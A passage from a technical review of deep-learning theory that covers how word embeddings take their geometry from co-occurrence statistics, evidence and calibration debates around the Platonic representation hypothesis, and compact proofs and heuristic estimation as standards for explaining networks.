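Here P_ij is the probability that a randomly chosen pair of nearby words consists of i and j, and P_i is the overall frequency of word i. An entry of M is positive if its two words occur together more often than they would if they were independent.

For a small example, suppose a text contains only the names of the seasons and yields 48 ordered pairs of nearby words:

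| | spring | summer | autumn | winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spring | 7 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| summer | 2 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| autumn | 1 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| winter | 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Each row sums to 12, so every word has frequency 1/4, and every cell would be 3 if the words were independent. A count c therefore becomes 2(c − 3)/(c + 3), so the counts 7, 2 and 1 become 0.8, −0.4 and −1. The resulting matrix has eigenvalues 1.8, 1.8, 0.6 and −1.

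The best two-dimensional embeddings use the two largest eigenvalues. Up to a rotation, they place spring at (0.95, 0), summer at (0, 0.95), autumn at (−0.95, 0) and winter at (0, −0.95). The seasons lie on a circle in calendar order, though the algorithm received only counts. A third dimension would separate spring and autumn from summer and winter. The eigenvalue −1 has no effect, because WWᵀ cannot have negative eigenvalues.

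As in a deep linear network with small weights, the strongest components appear first. The squared size of a component with eigenvalue λ reaches half its final value at t ≈ ln(λ/s₀)/λ, where s₀ is its initial value. With s₀ = 0.001, the circle forms at t ≈ 4.2 and the third dimension at t ≈ 10.7. Karkada and colleagues proved this for embeddings that start aligned with the eigenvectors. For small random embeddings, they derived the same result by dropping terms that should become negligible, but did not rigorously bound them.

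They tested the approximation by training 200-dimensional embeddings on two billion words of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. On a standard set of analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to queen", word2vec scored 68.0%, the approximation 65.1%, and direct factorisation of M 66.3%. An older theory used the matrix with entries log(P_ij/(P_iP_j)), which minimises the original loss when the number of dimensions is unlimited. Factorising that matrix scored only 8.4%, because the logarithm diverges for words that almost never occur together and the fit concentrates on those pairs. The first three learned components corresponded to biography, government and geography, but by the hundredth they had no recognisable meaning.

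*Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) gives a related account of next-word prediction models, describing concepts as principal components of the training text's statistics. It relies on an unconstrained-features model, so it does not explain how a transformer computes its representations.

### Symmetry in language

The circle in the example arises because each count depends only on how far apart two seasons are. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues proved in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) that the same happens for any set of words spaced evenly around a cycle. As in modular addition, M is then circulant, so its eigenvectors are Fourier waves and the embedding coordinates are sines and cosines.

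On Wikipedia, the excess co-occurrence of two months falls off roughly exponentially with the time between them. If the decay length is half a year, the second and third waves have 52% and 35% of the amplitude of the first. The two largest components therefore form a circle, and the others add ripples. Years do not wrap around, so they form an open curve. A linear readout can recover the date from a few components because a sum of slow waves can approximate a straight line.

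To find out how much the circle depends on how often months co-occur with each other, Karkada and colleagues set the co-occurrence of every pair of months to its chance value. With 25,000 words and 1,000 dimensions, the months still formed a circle in the right order. Words such as "ski" and "beach" also vary with the season, so the months' co-occurrences with them contain the missing information. Adding ten strongly seasonal words to the twelve months was enough to recover the order, but adding number words was not. In their model, the relevant eigenvalues grow with the number of seasonal words, so changing the 144 entries for pairs of months has little effect.

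They then looked for the same shapes in Gemma 2 2B, a language model with two billion parameters. They recorded the activations at the last token of short prompts ending in a month, a year or a US state. The months formed a circle and the years an open, rippled curve, as predicted from Wikipedia counts. For the states, the leading components varied slowly across the map in both Gemma and EmbeddingGemma, a smaller model that produces text embeddings.

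Some deviations came from the way Gemma splits text into tokens. It splits years into single digits, so 1735 and 1835 had unusually similar representations. The largest component of its representations of the states separated one-token names from two-token names, and Karkada and colleagues left it out of the comparison. The theory also does not cover the effect of context. When a prompt made clear that "May" was a month, the circle of months became more regular in later layers.

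These checks cover three kinds of words and compare the shapes of representations, but there is no derivation for transformers. The agreement may arise because language models learn correlations between pairs of words before more complex ones, an order for which Karkada and colleagues cite several studies. Because the counts are a property of the text, they could also produce similar shapes in separately trained models.

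### Gaussian copies of real images

For images, the counterpart of pair counts is the covariance between pixels. If networks used only the mean and covariance of their inputs, one could replace photographs with Gaussian vectors that match both, and theorems on Gaussian inputs with unequal variances would apply. This replacement fails for some tasks, such as predicting the parity of three random bits. Both classes then have the same mean and covariance, so their Gaussian replacements have the same distribution and no network could tell them apart.

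*Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) trains networks on artificial copies of CIFAR-10 and evaluates them on the real photographs throughout training. The simplest copy draws each class from a spherical Gaussian with the correct mean, a better one also matches the covariances, and generative networks provide closer approximations. Early in training, networks trained on the simple copies did about as well as networks trained on the photographs. They later fell behind, starting with those trained on the copy that matches only the means, as the networks trained on the photographs began to use correlations among three or more pixels. The order was the same in convolutional networks and in a vision transformer.

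The difference can be large by the end of training. *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) describes a classifier that separates the handwritten digits 3 and 6 from 4 and 7. Replacing the images with Gaussian vectors of the same mean and covariance changed its performance substantially, and its scores on the real images were clearly not Gaussian. Merging two digits into each class probably makes such a difference more likely, because a single Gaussian cannot represent two separate clusters.

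Theorems justify Gaussian replacements in some cases. *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that most of them concern fixed, usually untrained features. Its own result follows the features during training but assumes Gaussian inputs. *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (2025) shows that the replacement fails even for fixed random features when the numbers of features and examples grow like the square of the input dimension. It proposes keeping the low-order components of the features and replacing only the higher-order ones.

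### Measured and convenient assumptions

| Assumption | Evidence from natural data |
|---|---|
| Co-occurrence depends only on distance in time | Holds closely for months and years on Wikipedia, with distortions around the World Wars |
| M has no negative eigenvalues | False on Wikipedia, where they are about as numerous as positive ones |
| Means and covariances suffice early in training | Observed on CIFAR-10 in several architectures |
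| Few patterns are present at once | Plausible, but not measured in the networks' own training data |
| Patterns are perpendicular, and all relevant ones correlate equally with the label | Not measured |
| Every feature has m synonyms, and no group is ambiguous | Not measured for images; words such as "May" violate it |

A theory can still make useful predictions when one of its assumptions is false. Because of the negative eigenvalues, Karkada and colleagues usually mispredict the absolute size of the components, but they still predict the relative sizes and frequencies well. Researchers can also relax some convenient assumptions, as Shi and colleagues did by proving versions of their theorem for patterns that are not perpendicular. Liao and colleagues say they assume sparsity (few patterns present at once) mainly to make the analysis possible, though they consider it realistic.

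The most important assumption in both the pattern and hierarchical models is that small parts of the input correlate with the label, since learning failed when the experimenters removed that correlation. One can measure such correlations in text by counting, because the words are given, but in photographs one first has to decide what the parts are. Cagnetta and colleagues propose a test that avoids this problem, which is to swap real synonyms in a language model's input and measure whether its hidden representations change.

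## Whether separately trained networks learn the same representation

Word counts give a reason why two language models trained on similar text should arrange the months in the same way. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly that networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even different kinds of data, are converging on one representation, a statistical model of the world behind the data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, with images and sentences as shadows of the same objects. Most of the evidence concerns how similar the representations are. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), there is no consensus on what they converge to.

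### Two measures of similarity

The neurons in two separately trained networks don't match up one to one, and the networks often have different widths, so their activations can't be compared entry by entry. One can instead give both networks the same inputs and compare which inputs have similar activations in each network. To compare a vision model with a language model, one can use captioned images, giving the image to the vision model and the caption to the language model.

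Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is the centred alignment score from the first section, with a second network's kernel in place of the labels:

CKA = ⟨**K**, **L**⟩ / (‖**K**‖ ‖**L**‖).

Here **K** contains the inner products between the first network's activations on each pair of inputs, after subtracting the mean activation, and **L** contains the same for the second network. ⟨**K**, **L**⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. CKA equals 1 if the representations are the same up to rotation and overall scale.

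Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap uses less information. It is the fraction of the k inputs closest to a given input that are the same in both networks, averaged over all inputs.

Suppose that three networks each represent eight inputs by a single number:

| Input | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
| Network B | 0 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 100 | 110 | 101 | 111 |
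| Network C | 0 | 1 | 100 | 101 | 10 | 11 | 110 | 111 |

When a network represents each input by one number, CKA is the squared correlation between two networks' rows. Networks A and B have a CKA of 0.98 because both separate the first four inputs from the last four. But no input has the same nearest neighbour in both, so their overlap for k = 1 is 0. Networks A and C have an overlap of 1 but a CKA of only 0.04, because C keeps every close pair together and moves two of the pairs across the space. The measures disagree because CKA depends mostly on large distances, while the overlap depends only on which inputs are nearest to each other.

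### Evidence from vision and language models

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places, using the overlap with k = 10. Models that did well on more of the 19 classification tasks had more similar representations. They then compared vision models with language models on 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those of the vision models. More detailed captions also increased the overlap.

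The highest scores were about 0.16, so the two models shared 1.6 of 10 neighbours on average. Unrelated representations would score about 0.01 (10/1,023). The models agree far more than chance, but most of their neighbours still differ. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference. They chose this measure after finding only a very weak trend with CKA, and argue that the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter.

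Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and training favours simple solutions. They argue for these causes informally, but they also give a mathematical argument for convergence in an idealised world.

This world is a sequence of discrete events. Every event has exactly one image and one caption, and each of these identifies the event. A contrastive learner receives pairs of observations and learns to tell those that occurred close together in time from those drawn independently. At its optimum,

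f(x_a)·f(x_b) = log(P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))) + constant,

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. Replacing events by images or captions only relabels them, so it leaves these probabilities unchanged. A learner trained on images and one trained on captions therefore end with the same kernel, up to a constant. If two events occur together four times as often as chance predicts, both learners give them an inner product of log 4, or about 1.39, plus a constant.

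The argument covers one family of objectives, and it describes the optimum without showing that training reaches it. The one-to-one assumption is also unrealistic, because captions omit most of what a photograph contains and some ideas, such as a belief in freedom of speech, are hard to photograph. Huh and colleagues expect the representations of two kinds of data to become only as similar as their shared information allows.

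### Gradient noise in linear networks

Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, found a model in which the agreement is exact. Each network is a deep linear network placed between two fixed, invertible matrices, which stand for the rest of the architecture and differ between networks. Each network also receives the shared input x multiplied by its own invertible matrix. The labels are a linear function of x plus independent noise. The networks can have different depths and widths, provided they are wide enough to fit this function.

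A perfect fit does not determine the hidden representation. If W₂W₁ fits the data perfectly, so does (W₂T)(T⁻¹W₁) for any invertible matrix T, and T can stretch the hidden representation in any direction. Almost all global minima of the loss are therefore unaligned with one another.

Stochastic gradient descent favours some of these minima. To first order in the learning rate η, it behaves as if it minimised the average loss plus η times the average squared length of the gradient on a single example. Because the labels are noisy, these gradients remain non-zero even at the best fit, and their length depends on T.

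For example, take two uncorrelated inputs of variance 1, the target (4x₁, x₂) and equal noise on both outputs. The gradient term is then proportional to ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖². If W₁ is the identity and W₂ multiplies the two features by 4 and 1, the sum is 2 + 17 = 19. If each layer multiplies them by 2 and 1, the sum is 5 + 5 = 10, the smallest possible value. The noise therefore selects the hidden representation (2x₁, x₂), up to rotation.

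In general, minimising the gradient term makes the average of hhᵀ proportional to the average of ggᵀ in every hidden layer, which is one of the six relations that Ziyin and colleagues proposed. The fixed matrices cancel from this condition, so all hidden layers of both networks have the same inner products, up to a constant factor. In the example, the two features would have a ratio of 2 to 1 in every hidden layer at any depth. A four-layer network with balanced weights would instead have ratios of about 1.4, 2 and 2.8 in its three hidden layers.

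The theorem concerns the global minima of the approximate objective for small η, so it does not prove that SGD reaches them. It also requires the remaining errors to be independent of the inputs. Ziyin and Chuang note that alignment fails for general labels, which violate this requirement, and that weight decay favours a different balance between layers.

Without gradient noise, separately trained networks can learn different representations. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) studied a linear autoencoder, which reconstructs its input from a hidden representation. Gradient flow conserves the initial imbalance between the two layers, so two runs with independent random initial weights end with a CKA below 1 however much data they receive. In simulations of gradient descent without regularisation, none of 48 pairs of runs at any finite sample size came within 0.01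 of a CKA of 1. With weight decay, runs agreed reliably from 4,096 examples onwards. Whether two linear networks learn the same representation therefore depends on the training procedure, even when the task is identical.

### Equal predictions and similar representations

Another approach ignores training and asks how far a network's predictions determine its representation. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that they determine it up to a linear map for a large family of models. The core of the argument is short for a classifier whose probabilities p(y|x) are proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)), where f(x) is a d-dimensional representation and g(y) is the weight vector of class y. Comparing each class with a reference class y₀ gives

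f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = log(p(y|x) / p(y₀|x)).

If a second network assigns exactly the same probabilities, its representation f′ satisfies the same equations with its own weights g′. For d classes whose weight differences are linearly independent, these equations give Lf(x) = L′f′(x), where L and L′ are fixed matrices. If L is invertible, f(x) = L⁻¹L′f′(x) for every x. The argument requires at least d + 1 sufficiently varied classes, a plausible condition for a language model because its vocabulary is usually much larger than its width.

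Two representations can agree up to a linear map and still have a low CKA. If a representation has 100 uncorrelated features of equal size, multiplying one feature by ten and dividing its output weights by ten leaves the predictions unchanged, but the CKA between the old and new representations is 0.20.

The conclusion can also fail completely if the probabilities are only nearly equal. Suppose that two networks with two-dimensional representations sort inputs into five classes, numbered 0 to 4. Network A places class c on a circle of radius 20 at an angle of 72c degrees, and network B places it at 144c degrees. In both networks, each class's output weights are a unit vector pointing toward that class. Both networks give the correct class a probability above 0.99999, and none of their probabilities differ by more than one in a million. But class 0 lies between classes 1 and 4 in network A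 and between classes 2 and 3 in network B. With one input per class, the nearest-neighbor overlap for k = 2 and the CKA are both 0, and no linear map from one representation predicts any of the variation in the other.

The mismatch arises because the representation depends on the logarithms of the probabilities. For an input of class 0, network A gives class 1 a probability of about e⁻¹⁴ and network B gives it about e⁻³⁶. Both probabilities are too small to affect the loss much, but their logarithms are far apart. Two networks can therefore both have a low loss without having similar representations.

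Under stronger restrictions, nearly equal behaviour is enough for representations to match approximately. Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, studied transducers, which receive actions, emit outputs and track the past in hidden states. Linear transducers represent these states as vectors. For any behaviour that a finite-dimensional linear transducer can produce, all the smallest linear transducers that nearly reproduce it map onto a common one, with an error proportional to the difference in behaviour. Cifuentes also proved that no such result holds for ordinary transducers. Applying the linear result to neural networks requires assuming that they contain minimal linear transducers, which no experiment has yet shown.

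### Languages with a shared hierarchy

*A theory of platonic representations in language models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes predictions for transformers. It extends the random hierarchy model of Cagnetta and colleagues to two artificial languages that share the upper levels of the hierarchy but have different rules and symbols at the lower levels, so a sentence and its translation have the same high-level features but no words in common.

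The best predictor of the next word infers increasingly high-level features from the words so far, then works back down to the next word. Doshi and colleagues assume that successive layers store the results of these steps linearly. If so, the similarity between the representations of translations should be low in the first layers, peak in the middle and fall again towards the output. Eight-layer transformers showed this pattern, including when separate networks learned the two languages. The similarity was higher when the languages shared more levels.

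Doshi and colleagues set the rate at which used information fades to a value that matched the trained networks well, so this agreement is only partly a prediction. A stronger test uses the theory's implication that middle layers still carry language-specific information from earlier layers, which hides some of the shared structure. If so, subtracting the part of each layer that is linearly predictable from the layer before should make the representations of translations more similar. This happened in most layers of two language models with seven billion parameters, for English paired with Romanian and with Polish.

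Doshi and colleagues also distinguish representations that have the same neighbours from those that use the same directions. They trained a single network on both languages, fitted a linear readout of a shared feature to one language, and applied it to the other. The two languages had similar neighbourhoods even without mixed-language sentences in the training data, but the readout transferred only if the data included enough of these sentences. The amount of data needed for transfer was inversely proportional to the rate of mixing.

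### Calibration against shuffled data

Gröger, Wen and Brbić challenged the evidence from large models in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (February 2026) by showing that similarity scores can rise with model size even when the representations are unrelated.

One cause is width, because unrelated sets of activations in high dimensions correlate somewhat by chance, and CKA includes that correlation in its score. For n inputs, Shi, Han and colleagues give the expected CKA after random shuffling as √(d₁d₂)/(n − 1), where d₁ and d₂ are the effective numbers of dimensions of the two sets of activations. With 1,024 inputs and 100 effective dimensions in each network, unrelated representations score about 0.10. For overlap between k nearest neighbours, the corresponding value is k/(n − 1), which does not depend on width.

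Depth can also inflate similarity scores. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two models with 24 and 32 layers have 768 pairs of layers, so the highest score is likely to be well above the average by chance alone.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling one model's inputs, so that each image is paired with a random caption, and recomputing the highest score many times. They set a threshold c near the top of these shuffled scores and rescale the real score s to (s − c)/(1 − c), or to zero if s is below c. After this calibration, CKA and other global measures largely stopped increasing with model size. Neighbour overlap remained significant, but the models did not agree on the distances between neighbours. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge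 only on which inputs are close to each other.

### Relations, distances and scale

CKA and neighbour overlap differ in two ways. CKA is global and uses distances, while the overlap is local and uses only the identities of neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) separates these two differences by adding a global measure that does not compare distances directly. It builds a minimum spanning tree for each model, which is the network of links that connects all the inputs with the smallest total length, and counts how many links two models' trees share.

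After calibration, this score also tended to rise with model capacity. You et al. then weighted each shared link or neighbour by how closely its distance matched in the two models. The trend weakened at both the local and global scales as they required closer agreement. They conclude that models converge on relations between inputs, including global ones, but much less on distances.

Shi, Han and colleagues questioned how much global structure the tree measure captures. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. Across 136 pairs of vision and language models, these links made up about 88% of the tree links that both models in a pair shared, so the score mostly measures nearest-neighbour overlap. The models also shared more of the other links than chance predicts, but it is unresolved whether the number of these other shared links grows with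 model size.

Measured neighbour overlap also depends on the size of the test set. According to Shi, Han and colleagues, Koepke and colleagues found that overlap collapses on larger test sets when k stays fixed, and inferred that models share only coarse structure. When Shi, Han and colleagues ran their own tests with k = 10, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 on 256 images to 0.0085 on 16,384. But with more images, an input's ten nearest neighbours lie much closer to it, so the test measures agreement at a finer scale. The overlap expected by chance also falls, and the measured overlap rises from about 2 to about 14 times that level. When k grew in proportion to the number of images, the overlap stayed nearly stable for k of 10 or more.

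### The effect of calibrating a maximum

In October 2026, Shi, Han and colleagues also attributed the loss of the CKA trend partly to the calibration itself. When the score is a maximum over layers, the pair of layers with the highest chance score sets the threshold, even if a different pair has the highest real score. Suppose a small model scores 0.30 with a threshold of 0.10, and a larger one scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30. After calibration, the small model scores 0.22 and the larger one 0.14, so their order reverses.

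They measured trends as rank correlations between language-model size and CKA with vision models:

| Language models | Before calibration | After calibrating the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

After calibration, the trend remained only in Pythia, where CKA grew faster than the threshold. When Shi, Han and colleagues compared the models at a fixed depth (the middle or last layer), calibration did not change the direction of the trend in any family. Global convergence therefore remains an open question. The evidence is limited for LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, which have only three sizes each.

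Neighbour overlap was stable under calibration, but it can change with how activations are preprocessed. Huh and colleagues cut off unusually large activation values before scaling each activation vector to unit length. In the middle layers of BLOOMZ, omitting the cut-off reversed the trends with model size, from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap and from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA. So even the best-supported part of the hypothesis can depend on how researchers treat a few extreme activations.

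### Untrained networks

Shuffling gives the score expected from unrelated representations. But networks can have related representations without having learned anything, as very wide random networks of the same kind do. Shuffling breaks the pairing of inputs, so the shuffled baseline does not account for this agreement.

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, measured how similar the representations of 16 language models are, using 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. The models had 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. For the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters, they also measured the similarity between randomly initialised versions. The average CKA between two models was 0.864 without training and 0.612 with it. Neighbour overlap with k = 5 was also lower with training, at 0.435 compared with 0.592.

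Training thus made these models less alike on both measures. Much of the difference may arise in the later layers. Usama and Chang divided each trained model at the layer where a linear classifier could first predict whether the model's answer would be correct. The average CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it.

The models' representations were more alike on problems that most of the models failed. CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most four of the 14 models solved and 0.830 on those that at least ten solved. Mathematics was the exception, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones.

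These results suggest that high similarity between language models is not good evidence of learned convergence unless it is compared with an untrained baseline. They matter less for comparisons between vision and language models. Two untrained language models can be similar because they receive the same text, but an image and its caption have almost nothing in common until a network has learned what they depict. Agreement above the shuffled level is therefore better evidence of learning when a vision model is compared with a language model.

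### Theorems and measurements

No theorem describes how the similarity between nonlinear networks changes with their size when they are trained on different data and have not reached an exact optimum. This is what the experiments on large models measure.

| Result | Type of agreement | Conditions that large models do not meet or may not meet |
|---|---|---|
| Huh and colleagues | Equal kernels, up to a constant | One-to-one observations; optimal contrastive learners |
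| Ziyin and Chuang | Equal kernels, up to scale | Linear networks; the same linear target; errors independent of the inputs |
| Roeder and colleagues | Equal up to a linear map | Identical predictions over the same outputs |
| Cifuentes | Approximately matching structure | Minimal linear transducers inside the networks |

Another theorem by Shi, Han and colleagues comes close to the pattern Gröger and colleagues reported. In a small contrastive model, learners with two different objectives eventually agree on the order of all distances but not on the distances themselves, so their neighbours match exactly while their CKA stays below 1. Real models do not seem to differ in this way. If they did, some increasing function would convert the distances in one representation into those in the other. For the 136 pairs of vision and language models, the best such function explained only about 0.1%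 more of the discrepancy than a straight line did.

The calculation by Doshi and colleagues matches the experiments most closely, since it predicts neighbourhood similarity between separately trained transformers. It assumes that the networks carry out optimal inference and store each step in a particular way, so it does not explain why training produces such networks. A theorem that explained this would need to assume more than a low loss, because the two five-class networks make almost identical predictions but their representations have no similarity.

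## Proof, heuristic argument and prediction as standards of explanation

An explanation of what a network has learned must cover more than its outputs, but researchers disagree about what it should provide. Some want a proof that the network performs well, some want an estimate that is derived from the network's structure but may be wrong, and others want a theory of training whose predictions match experiments.

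### Compact proofs

Understanding how a network works should make it easier to prove things about it. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tests this idea on 151 small transformers, trained from different random seeds to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer has a single attention head, which takes a weighted average over the four inputs. On average, the models are right on 99.92% of all possible inputs.

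The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it. It then copies what it attends to, so the largest number usually dominates.

A proof in this setting consists of a program that computes a number from the weights and an argument that this number never exceeds the model's true accuracy. The proof's length is measured by the compute needed to run the program. The brute-force proof runs the model on all 64⁴, or 16.8 million, inputs. A "cubic" proof checks far fewer cases by using the averaging in the attention head. If the model is right on certain inputs with at most three distinct numbers, it must also be right on the inputs that mix them. Shorter proofs also use the fact that the head gives little weight to numbers far below the maximum. They use a worst-case bound on what those numbers contribute instead of checking each one.

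| Proof | Operations | Unexplained dimensions | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 70.2% |

The unexplained dimensions are the free parameters left after granting the proof's assumptions about structure. Across 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer of them. Some correlation was expected, since proof length and the number of unexplained dimensions both increase with the amount a proof must check case by case. At fixed length, which is a more informative comparison, proofs that summarise all the attention scores by a single pattern gave tighter guarantees for models whose scores fitted the pattern better. For the strategy with the clearest trend, the fit accounted for 41% of the variation between models. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) accordingly treats compact proofs as a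 way to grade explanations from any source, since accurate explanations should tighten the bound and simple ones should shorten the proof.

The main obstacle is error with no known structure. The attention scores come from a product of several matrices, and replacing the whole product with its main pattern causes only a small error. Replacing each matrix separately also causes small errors, but their worst-case combined error is orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, which makes the guarantee useless. For example, 10,000 errors of size 0.001 with random signs add up to about 0.1, but a proof has to allow for a total of 10 unless it can rule out that the signs agree. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't compound.

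### The presumption of independence

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded this work, considers proof too strict a standard for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes assuming no structure until someone points it out. For example, nobody has proved how often 0 occurs among the decimal digits of π, but one time in ten is a sensible estimate because nobody knows of a reason for any digit to be more common. This presumption of independence means treating quantities as unrelated unless an argument connects them. A heuristic estimator is an algorithm that takes a precisely defined quantity and a set of such arguments, and returns an estimate. Unlike a proof, this estimate can be overturned by new arguments.

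ARC also applied this approach to the transformers that find the largest of several numbers. Its argument roughly followed the cubic proof but approximated the errors instead of bounding them, and its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees were. Gross and colleagues suggest relaxing worst-case bounds in this way too, so the two groups disagree more about whether proof remains a realistic goal than about the obstacle.

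ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the potential gain with a hypothetical catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of the catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring it directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but measuring the three conditions separately takes about three million. The risk is that the independence assumption is wrong. If the conditions always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

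### Measuring an explanation in bits

ARC grades explanations by surprise accounting. The total surprise is the number of bits needed to state the explanation's observations, plus the surprise that remains given those observations. ARC's example is an eight-input logic circuit that outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations. Each row below adds one observation.

| Observation | Bits in the explanation | Bits remaining | Total |
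|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR, which is TRUE for three quarters of random inputs | 1 | 106.3 | 107.3 |
| The NOT gates make the two halves of the circuit tend to disagree | 16 | 91.2 | 107.2 |
| Each AND in one half matches an OR in the other, so the halves are exact opposites | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An explanation is complete in this sense if its total surprise is no larger than the number of bits of selection that produced the behaviour. It need not be elegant. If a network has memorised unrelated facts, a lookup table is an adequate explanation unless someone finds another with lower total surprise.

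### One step through a ReLU layer

To estimate a network's average output without running it, one can follow the distribution of its activations from layer to layer. Suppose that the input z to a ReLU neuron is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ². If φ is the standard Gaussian density and Φ its cumulative distribution function, the neuron's output has

mean m = μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ) and

variance v = (μ² + σ²)Φ(μ/σ) + μσφ(μ/σ) − m².

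For μ = 0 and σ = 1, these are 0.399 and 0.341. A neuron in the next layer adds up such outputs with weights wⱼ. Under the presumption of independence, its input has mean Σⱼ wⱼmⱼ and variance Σⱼ wⱼ²vⱼ. The calculation can continue if this input is also treated as Gaussian.

Suppose that two ReLU neurons receive z and −z, and that the next neuron subtracts the second output from the first. Assuming that the outputs are independent gives the difference a variance of 0.341 + 0.341 = 0.682. But ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, so the true variance is 1. This error makes the estimated mean after another ReLU 0.329 instead of 0.399. Including the outputs' covariance of −0.159 corrects the variance, since 0.682 + 2 × 0.159 = 1.

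Covariances are not always enough. If the next neuron adds the two outputs, it receives |z|, which is never negative. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance is sometimes negative, so the estimated mean after the next ReLU is 0.824 instead of the true 0.798. First- and second-order cumulants are means and covariances. Correcting the error requires cumulants of third and higher order, which measure departures from a Gaussian distribution. Cumulant propagation, which Christiano, Neyman and Xu introduced in 2022, tracks cumulants up to a chosen order K.

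### Wide random networks

For wide networks with random weights, this method can be more efficient than sampling. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) use a particular network's weights to estimate its average output over Gaussian inputs. They prove that, for a network of width n and fixed depth, a version of cumulant propagation matches the accuracy of sampling and is faster by a factor of order n. The theorem assumes polynomial activations and a target squared error of order 1/n² or less, and the evidence for ReLU is experimental.

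The method works because different neurons in a random network of large width n are only weakly dependent, with covariances of order 1/√n. The squared error from ignoring cumulants above order K therefore shrinks like 1/nᴷ. At width 256, the best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, they began to fall behind sampling at K = 4. These comparisons are based on the number of arithmetic operations, and the current code often runs slower than sampling.

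The advantage was larger for rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated the probability that a neuron's input exceeded a high threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples. The relative error was below 30% even for probabilities near one in 570,000, where a sample of that size would almost never contain such an event.

### What training changes

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares this result to part of the base case of a proof by induction. The missing inductive step would update the estimator's information about the network after each step of training.

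Such information is necessary because training adjusts the weights together to reduce the loss, and can create dependence that a low-order method ignores. Suppose a network has learned two independent features a and b, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a third feature c = ab, as it might for a parity task. All the means and pairwise covariances are zero, so a method that stops at K = 2 treats the features as independent. It estimates that all three equal +1 with probability 1/8, but the true probability is 1/4. The third-order cumulant contains the missing information. However, a layer of 256 neurons has about 2.8 million groups of three, and many more groups of four or more, any of which might matter.

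ARC's proposed solution is to give the estimator an explanation that points out the relevant structure. Its matching sampling principle is the conjecture that every architecture has an estimator that, given a suitable explanation, matches the squared error of sampling in the same computing time. Such an explanation should exist for every setting of the weights and be not much larger than the network. The estimator must answer a randomly chosen question about the network, because otherwise the explanation could just state the answer.

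The estimator must also be "mechanistic", meaning that it derives its estimate from the network's structure instead of generalising from examples. ARC has no formal definition of this term but offers an example. Suppose that a network is known to return 1 on 100 of its 2ⁿ possible inputs, and that nothing known about its structure suggests an average output other than zero. Sampling would give an average of 1, but a mechanistic estimator should give 100/2ⁿ, because nothing in the known structure indicates that the other inputs produce similar outputs.

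Even tiny trained networks have so far been difficult to explain. ARC's *AlgZoo* describes recurrent networks, which read their input one number at a time, trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For a network with ten parameters, the researchers predicted the error rate of about 1 in 13,000 using a handful of operations, with a total surprise of about 40 bits. For one with 432 parameters, they worked out what several neurons compute, including one that approximately stores the largest number before the latest one. They used the same idea to build a larger network by hand that was 99% accurate, compared with 95.3% for the trained one. But they could not turn this understanding into an accuracy estimate that competes with sampling, so by ARC's standard they have not explained the trained network.

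### Learning mechanics

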